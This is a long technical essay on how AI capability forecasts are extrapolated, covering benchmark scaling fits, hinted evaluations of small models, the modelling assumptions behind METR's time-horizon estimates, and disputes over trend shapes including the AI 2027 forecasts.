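This is good evidence for direct fitting at short range, since even the largest extrapolation was less than tenfold. Over longer distances, the shape of the formula matters more. The simple power law is an S-curve, but it is steepest when Q is 37%, whereas the usual symmetric S-curve is steepest at 50%. If the systems that scored 1% and 8% differ only in size, the simple power law predicts 72% for the 175-billion-parameter system and the symmetric curve predicts 99%. The real score was 80%.

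The Apple researchers also left out every run less than 5 points above chance when fitting the power law, because scores near chance were too noisy. The rule is sensible, but it limits the method to tasks on which some systems have already begun to succeed. In the invented exam, it would exclude all three systems, and the laboratory would have nothing to fit. The errors of about 2 points therefore cannot be used to judge forecasts for abilities that no existing system has started to show. The researchers write that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task.

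Scores on many tasks do not improve smoothly with scale. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from earlier experiments and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

Some of this irregularity came from the experiments rather than the tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices and different prompts. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend when the systems' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

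The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, so it isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general. It is consistent with the Apple results, because the Apple researchers used a single training recipe and a chosen set of popular benchmarks, and kept only runs clearly above chance. When they trained other systems on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A forecaster should therefore plot the scores for the particular task and training data before fitting a curve, rather than rely on one that worked on another benchmark.

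### Giving small systems part of the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues get useful scores from systems that would otherwise score at the floor. They make the benchmark easier in small steps, measured by a *hint level* that is zero for the original benchmark. One method puts the beginning of a correct solution in the prompt, and another gives the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third uses a stronger system that has seen the solution, and mixes its predictions with the smaller system's at each token.

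Without hints, Delphi systems stay near zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of a solution visible, every system from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scores above 7%. Scores also rise smoothly with the hint level, so the researchers fit compute and hints together. With x for log compute and h for the hint level, the main part of their formula is

score = b + (a − b) / (1 + e^(−(c₁x + c₂h + c₃)))

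where b and a are the lower and upper limits of the curve. They then set h to zero to forecast the original benchmark.

When they fitted this to Delphi systems with at most 10^20 FLOP, using the third kind of hint, the forecast for the 10^23 FLOP system was within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An S-curve fitted to the same systems without hints was 13 points too low. For other families and harder benchmarks, they averaged forecasts from the first two kinds of hint. With only the two smallest Qwen2.5 systems, the unhinted curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter system would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition. It scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Across all their tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

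The two-step method predicted almost no improvement for the Delphi systems and was wrong by 16 to 24 points, because a curve from loss to score also has nothing to fit when every score is near zero. Adding stronger systems from outside the family fixed that curve, but then small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the score. A developer training the strongest system in existence would have no stronger systems to add.

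The forecast is outside the convex hull even with hints, because the largest fitted Delphi system had only a thousandth of the target's compute. Adding the hint level as a variable makes the target look closer, even though the observations are the same. The target's Gower distance from the largest fitted system is 2.0 on log compute alone, but 1.0 when the hint level is included, because the hint level is zero for both.

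The hints provide data from the steep part of the curve. In the formula, a small system with a strong hint can have the same value of c₁x + c₂h as a large system without one, so the forecast becomes an interpolation in that combined quantity. This works only if a given increase in the hint level is always worth the same increase in compute, including for large systems with no hints. The forecaster has to assume this equivalence instead of assuming where the rise begins.

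The new assumption is easier to check, because the exchange rate should already be constant among the small systems. On a graph of compute against hint level, lines joining equal scores should be straight and parallel. They nearly were for the third kind of hint. For solutions with hidden words, the lines flattened among the smaller Delphi systems, which suggests that the formula is only approximate there.

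A forecaster should also check that the hints distinguish between systems that all score zero without them. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues gave systems the correct answer with probability h. Every system that scores zero without hints then scores exactly h, so the extra results add no information. They prove that any hint whose effect depends only on the unhinted score also adds no information.

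It also helps to compare forecasts from different kinds of hint. At extrapolation ratios above 10, hiding words gave forecasts for the largest Delphi system that were much too low, and showing the beginning of a solution gave forecasts that were much too high. The average of the two was fairly accurate because the errors happened to cancel, which a forecaster couldn't have counted on. The third kind of hint had an average error of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs at most of the compute levels, but 10.2 points with one run at each level. All these methods need a correct worked solution to every problem, so they can't be used for problems that nobody has solved.

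## When the measurement itself is an extrapolation

METR estimates each system's time horizon from a curve fitted to the system's successes and failures, so every point on its chart depends on the assumed shape of that curve, even before anyone fits a trend to the points.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete software tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Kwa (2026) calculates that an ordinary average would make the human times about 25% longer. For the 29% of tasks without a usable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

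An AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR assumes that the probability of passing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is an S-curve in the logarithm of task length, where h sets the curve's position and β sets its steepness. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

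When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving the equation for any other probability p gives

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

and the 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, since h and β fix the whole curve. Kwa points out that a system can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon by getting better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

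Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6 and a curve on which the system would pass 37% of 30-hour tasks and 20% of tasks lasting about 124 hours. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it had no observations of the part of the curve below 37%. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds. Kwa says that estimating a 99% horizon requires about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, and the whole suite had fewer than 300.

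Even within the observed range, a few tasks can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) examines METR's original suite, which had only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all of the roughly six tasks of 2 to 4 hours, most of which were cybersecurity puzzles. The S-curve had to pass between these two results and fitted neither well.

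### Twelve hours, nine hours or seven

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026, Alexander Barry tested how much modelling choices matter for the strongest systems. The task suite then had about 230 tasks, from 1 second to more than 20 hours long. Barry concentrated on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and so the one closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

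Some of Barry's alternatives kept the S-curve but changed its details, such as giving every system the same steepness or assuming that even a trivial task has a 0.5% chance of failure. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or simply averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% one.

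The choice of tasks had a larger effect. METR had published about 15% of the tasks in the suite, so developers could have seen them. Excluding those tasks reduced the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the estimates for most other systems changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts on four of them, compared with 0 to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

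Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so its successes were probably genuine. If so, the difference between 7 and 12 hours reflects how many optimisation tasks METR happened to include.

The strangest result came from making the system better. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. These are the success rates on the two curves, calculated from their 50% and 80% horizons:

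| Task length | Curve for the actual results | Curve with every short task passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

For each failure, the fit adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of failure that the curve predicted. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success, a failure adds a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for failing a task rated at 50%. AI systems do occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fit reduces the penalties for those failures by lowering the predicted success rate on short tasks. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, this usually makes the whole curve flatter.

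A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. For a weaker system, tasks on both sides of the 50% point constrain where the curve crosses it, and Barry found no substantial drop in the horizon for any system except Opus 4.6. There were few tasks longer than 12 hours and none longer than 30, so nothing prevented Opus 4.6's flatter curve from crossing 50% later. In effect, occasional failures on tasks of a few minutes added three hours to its horizon.

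METR had just corrected a mistake that worked the same way. Its software penalized steepness, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside METR's confidence intervals, and that task selection is the biggest source of uncertainty. This is correct for the choices tested one at a time, but the intervals are extremely wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. This interval is conditional on the kind of curve used, because METR fits the same kind to every resample. Its upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite, and estimates in that range depend entirely on the formula.

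### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Barry also compared the curves by removing one family of tasks for each system, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The S-curve with the same steepness for every system gave the smallest errors on both measures. Estimating a separate steepness for each system seems to add more noise than information, which is a good reason to prefer the shared one for tasks up to 30 hours. With the shared steepness, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes.

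All the S-curves also assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their simpler statistical model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of the AI system, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. They let f be any smooth curve that never falls, the same for all systems. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes METR's S-curve with a shared steepness.

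The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The flat stretch also makes horizons there hard to measure. An analyst estimates a horizon by finding the task length whose difficulty matches the system's ability. If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast as usual with each doubling of length, the same error in estimated ability shifts the horizon by five times as many doublings. The largest changes were for GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Barry's conclusion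 that reasonable choices stay inside the intervals therefore doesn't hold for all the older systems.

Nguyen and Fithian's second statistical model comes from item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. It gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ. It also allows for one system's repeated attempts at the same task to have similar results. In 83% of cases the attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under METR's assumptions. METR describes the same pattern for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same task eight times is therefore much less informative than running eight different tasks.

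To compare the formulas, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models had smaller average errors than the S-curve with a shared steepness on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems of middling ability, and for most individual systems the difference was too uncertain to establish. For the strongest systems, all three curves nearly coincided. The evidence for the flat stretch is good, but including it changes the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones.

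One of their checks supports METR's chart in a different way. They rescaled the estimated abilities, the values of α, to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled values were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the new horizons were, which are calculated using the curved f. METR's points may therefore be a good record of how able the systems are, even where converting ability into minutes is doubtful.

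*How to game the METR plot* recovers the same straight-line trend using only each system's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed steepness for the S-curve. shash42, who wrote it, suspected that the S-curve guaranteed the trend. A METR employee replied that many other curves also give an exponential trend on these tasks, including a crude one the employee had fitted as a test. Using the same conversion from accuracy to task length for every system can't by itself produce steady progress over time, because the conversion doesn't use release dates, but it does determine how large a given improvement looks.

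### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats the length of each task as exactly known. Barry estimated the error in these lengths by comparing different people's times on the same tasks, and by comparing experts' estimates with measured times. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of the experts' estimates were within a factor of 4.

Such errors don't average out among the longest tasks in the suite. When many noisy estimates are sorted by size, the largest tend to be overestimates. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than their labels, which makes the strongest systems look better than they are. As a rough check, Barry capped every length at 8 hours, and recent 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%.

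Barry's more ambitious correction was also an extrapolation. The method adds artificial noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes as the noise increases, and extends that relation back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original. But adding as much noise as the data already contained increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, and Barry warns against relying on the corrected figures.

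The corrections matter more in combination because most of them lower the horizon. When Barry corrected for noise and excluded the public tasks, four versions of the curve gave horizons of 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. Two of the four were just below the 5.3-hour lower bound of Cotra's reported interval. One of the methods that assume no fixed shape for the curve sometimes gave no 50% horizon, because the success rate it estimated never fell below 50% within the suite.

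A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested whether the same problem affects the trend by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and doubling times. This made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. METR ignores people's failed attempts, but a person giving up after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. In every variation, though, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

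The difference follows from the logarithmic scale. If every human time is too short by a factor c, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and

log(c × horizon) = log c + log(horizon)

The whole trend line moves up by log c, and its slope stays the same.

A stable doubling time is still not enough to date a milestone, because the measured horizons could all be too long or too short. If they were off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the date of a month-long horizon would move by about eight months at the 207 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. A 10% error in the doubling time would move the date less, by about four and a half months over the six and a half doublings between o3 and that milestone.

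The slope is also reliable only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the available data can't test. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. If each measured tenfold increase in task length were really a 12.6-fold increase for a person of constant skill, every doubling on METR's chart would represent 1.1 doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter.

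Kwa describes a concern raised by Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks lacked measured human times. If experts' estimates of those times were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, when the leading systems reached those tasks.

### What longer tasks can repair

By May 2026, METR's chart carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite. The suite had become too easy. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people 8 hours or less.

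*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In the old suite, a horizon of 25 hours, for example, would have been close to the length of the longest tasks, leaving almost no longer ones to show whether the success rate really fell below one half. Adding longer tasks provides that evidence, so failures on easy tasks can't push the estimated horizon up as much. A forecaster can check any reported horizon by confirming that the suite contains plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than it, and that the system mostly passes the shorter ones and mostly fails the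 longer ones.

Adding new tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans, and could increase it. One attempt at a 100-hour task takes a professional two and a half working weeks, so measuring human times becomes expensive for the long tasks needed to test the leading systems. Cotra noted in March that long tasks had guessed times more often than short ones did. If the guesses for new tasks are as noisy as those Barry examined, a task labelled 100 hours could easily take 25 or 400.

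We also can't assume that f, the nearly linear relation between human time and difficulty, stays straight for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, writing a month before the update, saw no reason why it should. If f had another flat stretch at, say, 50 to 500 hours, a small gain in ability would produce a huge jump in the horizon. A steep stretch would make rapid progress look slow. They add that checks based on a straight line wouldn't reveal this, and recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time.

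Changing the tasks also changes what the horizon measures. METR (2026) had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" when it introduced an earlier version of the suite in January 2026. Part of any difference between horizons from the old and new suites may therefore come from the kinds of task in each. The safest comparison is between systems that attempted the same tasks.

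The open-ended tasks raise a different problem, because fitting the S-curve requires scoring every attempt as a pass or a failure. In one task, according to Newsroom America, AI systems designed new evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If no attempt passes, we can infer that the horizon is below the length of the tasks but not how far below, as with benchmark scores at the floor. Even when AI systems succeed, the horizon depends on how good a design has to be for a researcher to pass it.

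## Choosing the shape of a trend over time

A forecast for next year would lie outside the data even if every time horizon on METR's chart were exactly right. Since every forecast by date fails the hull test, it is more useful to compare the curves that fit the existing systems and see how much they differ at the date being forecast.

### Four curves through the same systems

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried this on METR's results for systems released up to December 2025. Moss's statistical model, like Nguyen and Fithian's second one, comes from item-response theory, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Each system's ability is the trend's value at its release date plus a random amount specific to that system. Ability converts directly into the logarithm of the time horizon, so if the ability trend is a straight line, the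 horizon doubles at a constant rate.

Moss tried four shapes for the trend and kept everything else the same. The table gives the average dates at which each shape reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used the 125-year horizon as a threshold for AI that automates coding.

| Trend in log horizon | Doubling time | One month | 125 years |
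|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Keeps shrinking | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | Can shrink or grow | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Grows without limit | Almost never | Almost never |

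Going from one month to 125 years takes about ten and a half doublings. The linear trend takes 46 months to do this, or 4.4 months per doubling, and the quadratic takes 25 months, or 2.4 months per doubling. The quadratic's average date for 125 years is a year and a half before the start of the linear trend's 95% interval. Each interval assumes that its own curve is right, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

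This table seems to use a calendar month of about 720 hours, not a working month of 167 hours. With a working month, the linear trend would give less than one hour for the end of 2025, but the leading systems had already reached about five hours by then.

The choice of curve also matters more than a large error in the level of the horizons. At 80% success, Moss gets horizons about ten times shorter for a random task of a given length than for a task of average difficulty for that length. Under the linear trend, switching between these definitions moves the date of a 125-year horizon by 20 months. Switching from the linear trend to the quadratic moves that date by 31 months at 50% success.

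To compare how well the curves fit, Moss left out one result at a time, predicted it from the rest, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities each curve assigned to the actual results. The totals differed by at most about 6 points. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for all four curves.

This check is easier to pass than it looks. Each system has its own random ability term, so its other results show how capable it is, and the trend hardly affects the prediction for the missing one. A curve would have to fit very badly to score much worse. Holding out all results from the newest systems would be a harder test, because the forecaster could predict their ability only from the trend.

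Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a range of plausible values for each constant, and uses the data to narrow it. The data hardly changed the prior for that date, so a forecast from the curve would just repeat the analyst's starting guess.

The data on systems released by December 2025 show no slowdown, but they don't rule out one in the next few years. The power law could have bent either way, and it bent upwards when fitted to the data. But the saturating curve, which has to flatten out eventually, fitted about as well.

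A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the longer series, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of each other. A longer record should help distinguish the curves because it shows more of their bend, but this one has a kink around 2024 that a single smooth curve fits poorly. The record also combines results from different tasks, since METR did not retest its pre-2023 systems when it enlarged the task suite.

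A trend that is a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, steady gains in ability should have made horizons grow quickly up to about 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards. The leading systems had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and their horizons then grew faster instead of more slowly, so ability may have sped up more than the chart suggests.

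### An S-curve that had already turned

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. They took METR's 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted turning point, where the curve is steepest and has reached half its ceiling, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had considered an S-curve too, but their fit put the turning point far in the future.

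The date of the turning point gives a rough value for the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates at the time as 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The S-curve's typical error is only about 5 minutes, so its value at the turning point in early June must be near 100 minutes, and its ceiling near twice that, or 200 minutes.

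Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems in the fit, had already passed that ceiling. METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the paper appeared, with a horizon of about five hours.

The early turning point probably comes mostly from how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas they minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2, and GPT-5 a horizon 10% longer than its measured 2 hours 17 minutes:

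| Error | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten times too long | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, 10% too long | 188 | 0.009 |

Fitting the trend in minutes gives the small miss on GPT-5 about 2,000 times as much weight as the huge miss on GPT-2, while fitting it in logarithms gives the GPT-2 miss almost 600 times as much weight as the GPT-5 miss. Fitting in minutes is therefore close to fitting only the last few systems, which all came out within about a year. Over such a short period, it is hard to tell an exponential from a straight line or the middle of an S-curve.

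The better scale depends on the noise. The uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length, and proportionally larger for the longest horizons. METR reports that on its original task suite, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. Squared error in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain measurements, so logarithms seem the better choice. But on a log scale, a doubtful early point such as GPT-2 can tilt the whole line.

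METR gives another reason not to fit an S-curve before growth has slowed. As with benchmark scores near chance, the early part of the curve is a poor guide to its ceiling, and small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". A fit that puts the turning point far in the future has the same problem, so the distant turning point was not good evidence against a plateau either.

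### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a formula with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents ordinary training. The reasoning part represents training a system to work through a problem before answering, and it is zero for systems without such training. Each part follows an S-curve over release dates. In the fit, the base part reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part would reach its own in June 2026. The formula stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it.

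The idea behind the formula is reasonable. Each S-curve is almost exponential at first, so their product is too, and its growth rate drops as each curve levels off. Ge and colleagues prove this for S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. On this account, past growth looked like a single exponential because a new technology arrived whenever the gains from an old one levelled off, and growth would stop if no more new technologies arrived.

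The evidence for the formula is weaker. The mean squared error was 204 with S-curves for both parts, 340 with METR's single exponential, and 2,875 with exponentials for both parts. But the fit maximised the probability of the observed passes and failures rather than minimising this error. If it had minimised the error, the product of two exponentials could not have done eight times worse than METR's formula, because the two are practically the same when γ₂ is close to zero. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

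Ge and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors are not directly comparable. They also write that data alone cannot rule out either view, and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

### The curves against later systems

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares the 27-hour figure with the values the earlier curves give for the same month. The two exponential rows start from METR's measurement of about one hour in March 2025.

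| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | At most about 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every seven months, METR's 2019–2025 trend | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 143 days, the trend for systems from 2024 on | 19 hours |
| Measured | Up to 27 hours |

The change of tasks makes the comparison rough but is unlikely to explain the eightfold gap between the S-curve's ceiling and the measurement. That S-curve was wrong, but one with a much higher ceiling and a later turning point is still possible.

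The two-part formula did badly too, because after July 2026 it falls below an exponential that was itself too low. But it is harder to refute, since Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no major breakthrough came. A defender can therefore explain continued growth by adding a third S-curve. To make the formula testable, a forecaster would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

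METR's seven-month trend would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, about 13 months later than it was actually reached. The trend missed because it assumed that the slope of 2019 to 2025 would persist; the exponential form was not clearly at fault. Kwa and colleagues had already found the faster slope among systems from 2024. They projected a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they will reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027.

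A shorter extrapolation did better. In January 2026, Cotra started from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. When Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards at about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure is close to the original median, although the tasks had changed by then. The forecast covered only a little over two doublings, and reasonable curves don't differ much over that distance.

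The data can largely settle the recent slope. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Moss's linear trend gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The November measurements did not yet show this slowdown.

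All these estimates of the recent doubling time, including Kwa and colleagues' 143 days, are between 3.6 and 4.7 months. They aren't independent, because they use many of the same systems and tasks. But ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times hardly affect the slope, and Epoch AI found that several other measures also accelerated at about the time the first reasoning systems appeared in 2024. The disagreement also makes little difference to a forecast of when the horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes nine and a half months at the faster rate and a little over twelve at the slower one.

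### The dispute over AI 2027

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the rapid automation of AI research in 2027. One of the forecasts behind it extends METR's 80% horizon to the level of a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

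If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / 0.1

With their central value of 4.5 months for T, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Writing α for the 10% reduction and H₀ for the starting horizon, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T/α.

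titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that H₀ has no effect on that date. A system that starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts with 15 minutes. The forecasters had also given no good reason for choosing 10%, and the original version treated it as exactly known, although it was one of the numbers that mattered most.

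The critique is most convincing where it fits two curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 data points. On the first curve, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The second is an exponential with a squared term added to its exponent. Both grow faster than an exponential and fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the time horizon is infinite on the first and a few months on the second. titotal concluded that 11 points could not support anything more complicated than METR's plain exponential.

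The forecasters agreed that many different curves fit these points. They said the recent speed-up was not strong evidence for their curve, and that they relied on two conceptual arguments. One is that an AI system far better than people at every coding task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

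Their other argument is that later doublings in task length should come more easily because long tasks require similar skills. Going from 1-minute tasks to 2-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks depends mostly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. A system that can do these things for one long task should soon be able to do them for others.

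titotal doubts both arguments. METR measures the absolute success rate, so as long as longer tasks bring more failures, the horizon stays finite, however well the system compares with people. The forecasters had conceded this possibility in their original write-up. Long tasks may also be harder for AI systems to learn, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short exercises.

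The conceptual arguments give some reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but they don't establish when it would start or support 10% over any other number. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later guessed that this speedup would become substantial for tasks of weeks to months, and that the chosen curve was too aggressive at short horizons. If he is right, nobody could have tested the idea on 2025 data, because the longest horizons then were a few hours.

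The forecasters also replied to the point about nanoseconds. They think the doubling time depends on how capable systems are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which moves the whole curve later. This removes the absurd result, but the forecaster then needs a doubling time for every horizon, and the formula has to supply it for horizons longer than any measured one.

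Mistakes in the calculation mattered about as much as the choice of curve. Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, found these mistakes. Correcting them moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Later data could not settle the dispute either. A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on tdo's post noted. GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes in February 2026. But titotal had established that the graph did not come from the forecasters' simulation, and Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the simulation.

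The formula itself did much better. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the projection for February 2026 is 78 minutes if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 70 minutes if every doubling takes 4.5 months. Both figures leave out a further speed-up that the simulation added for AI-assisted research. The measurement fits either curve, because the two differed little after ten months.

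### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace those researchers would arrive before 2029.

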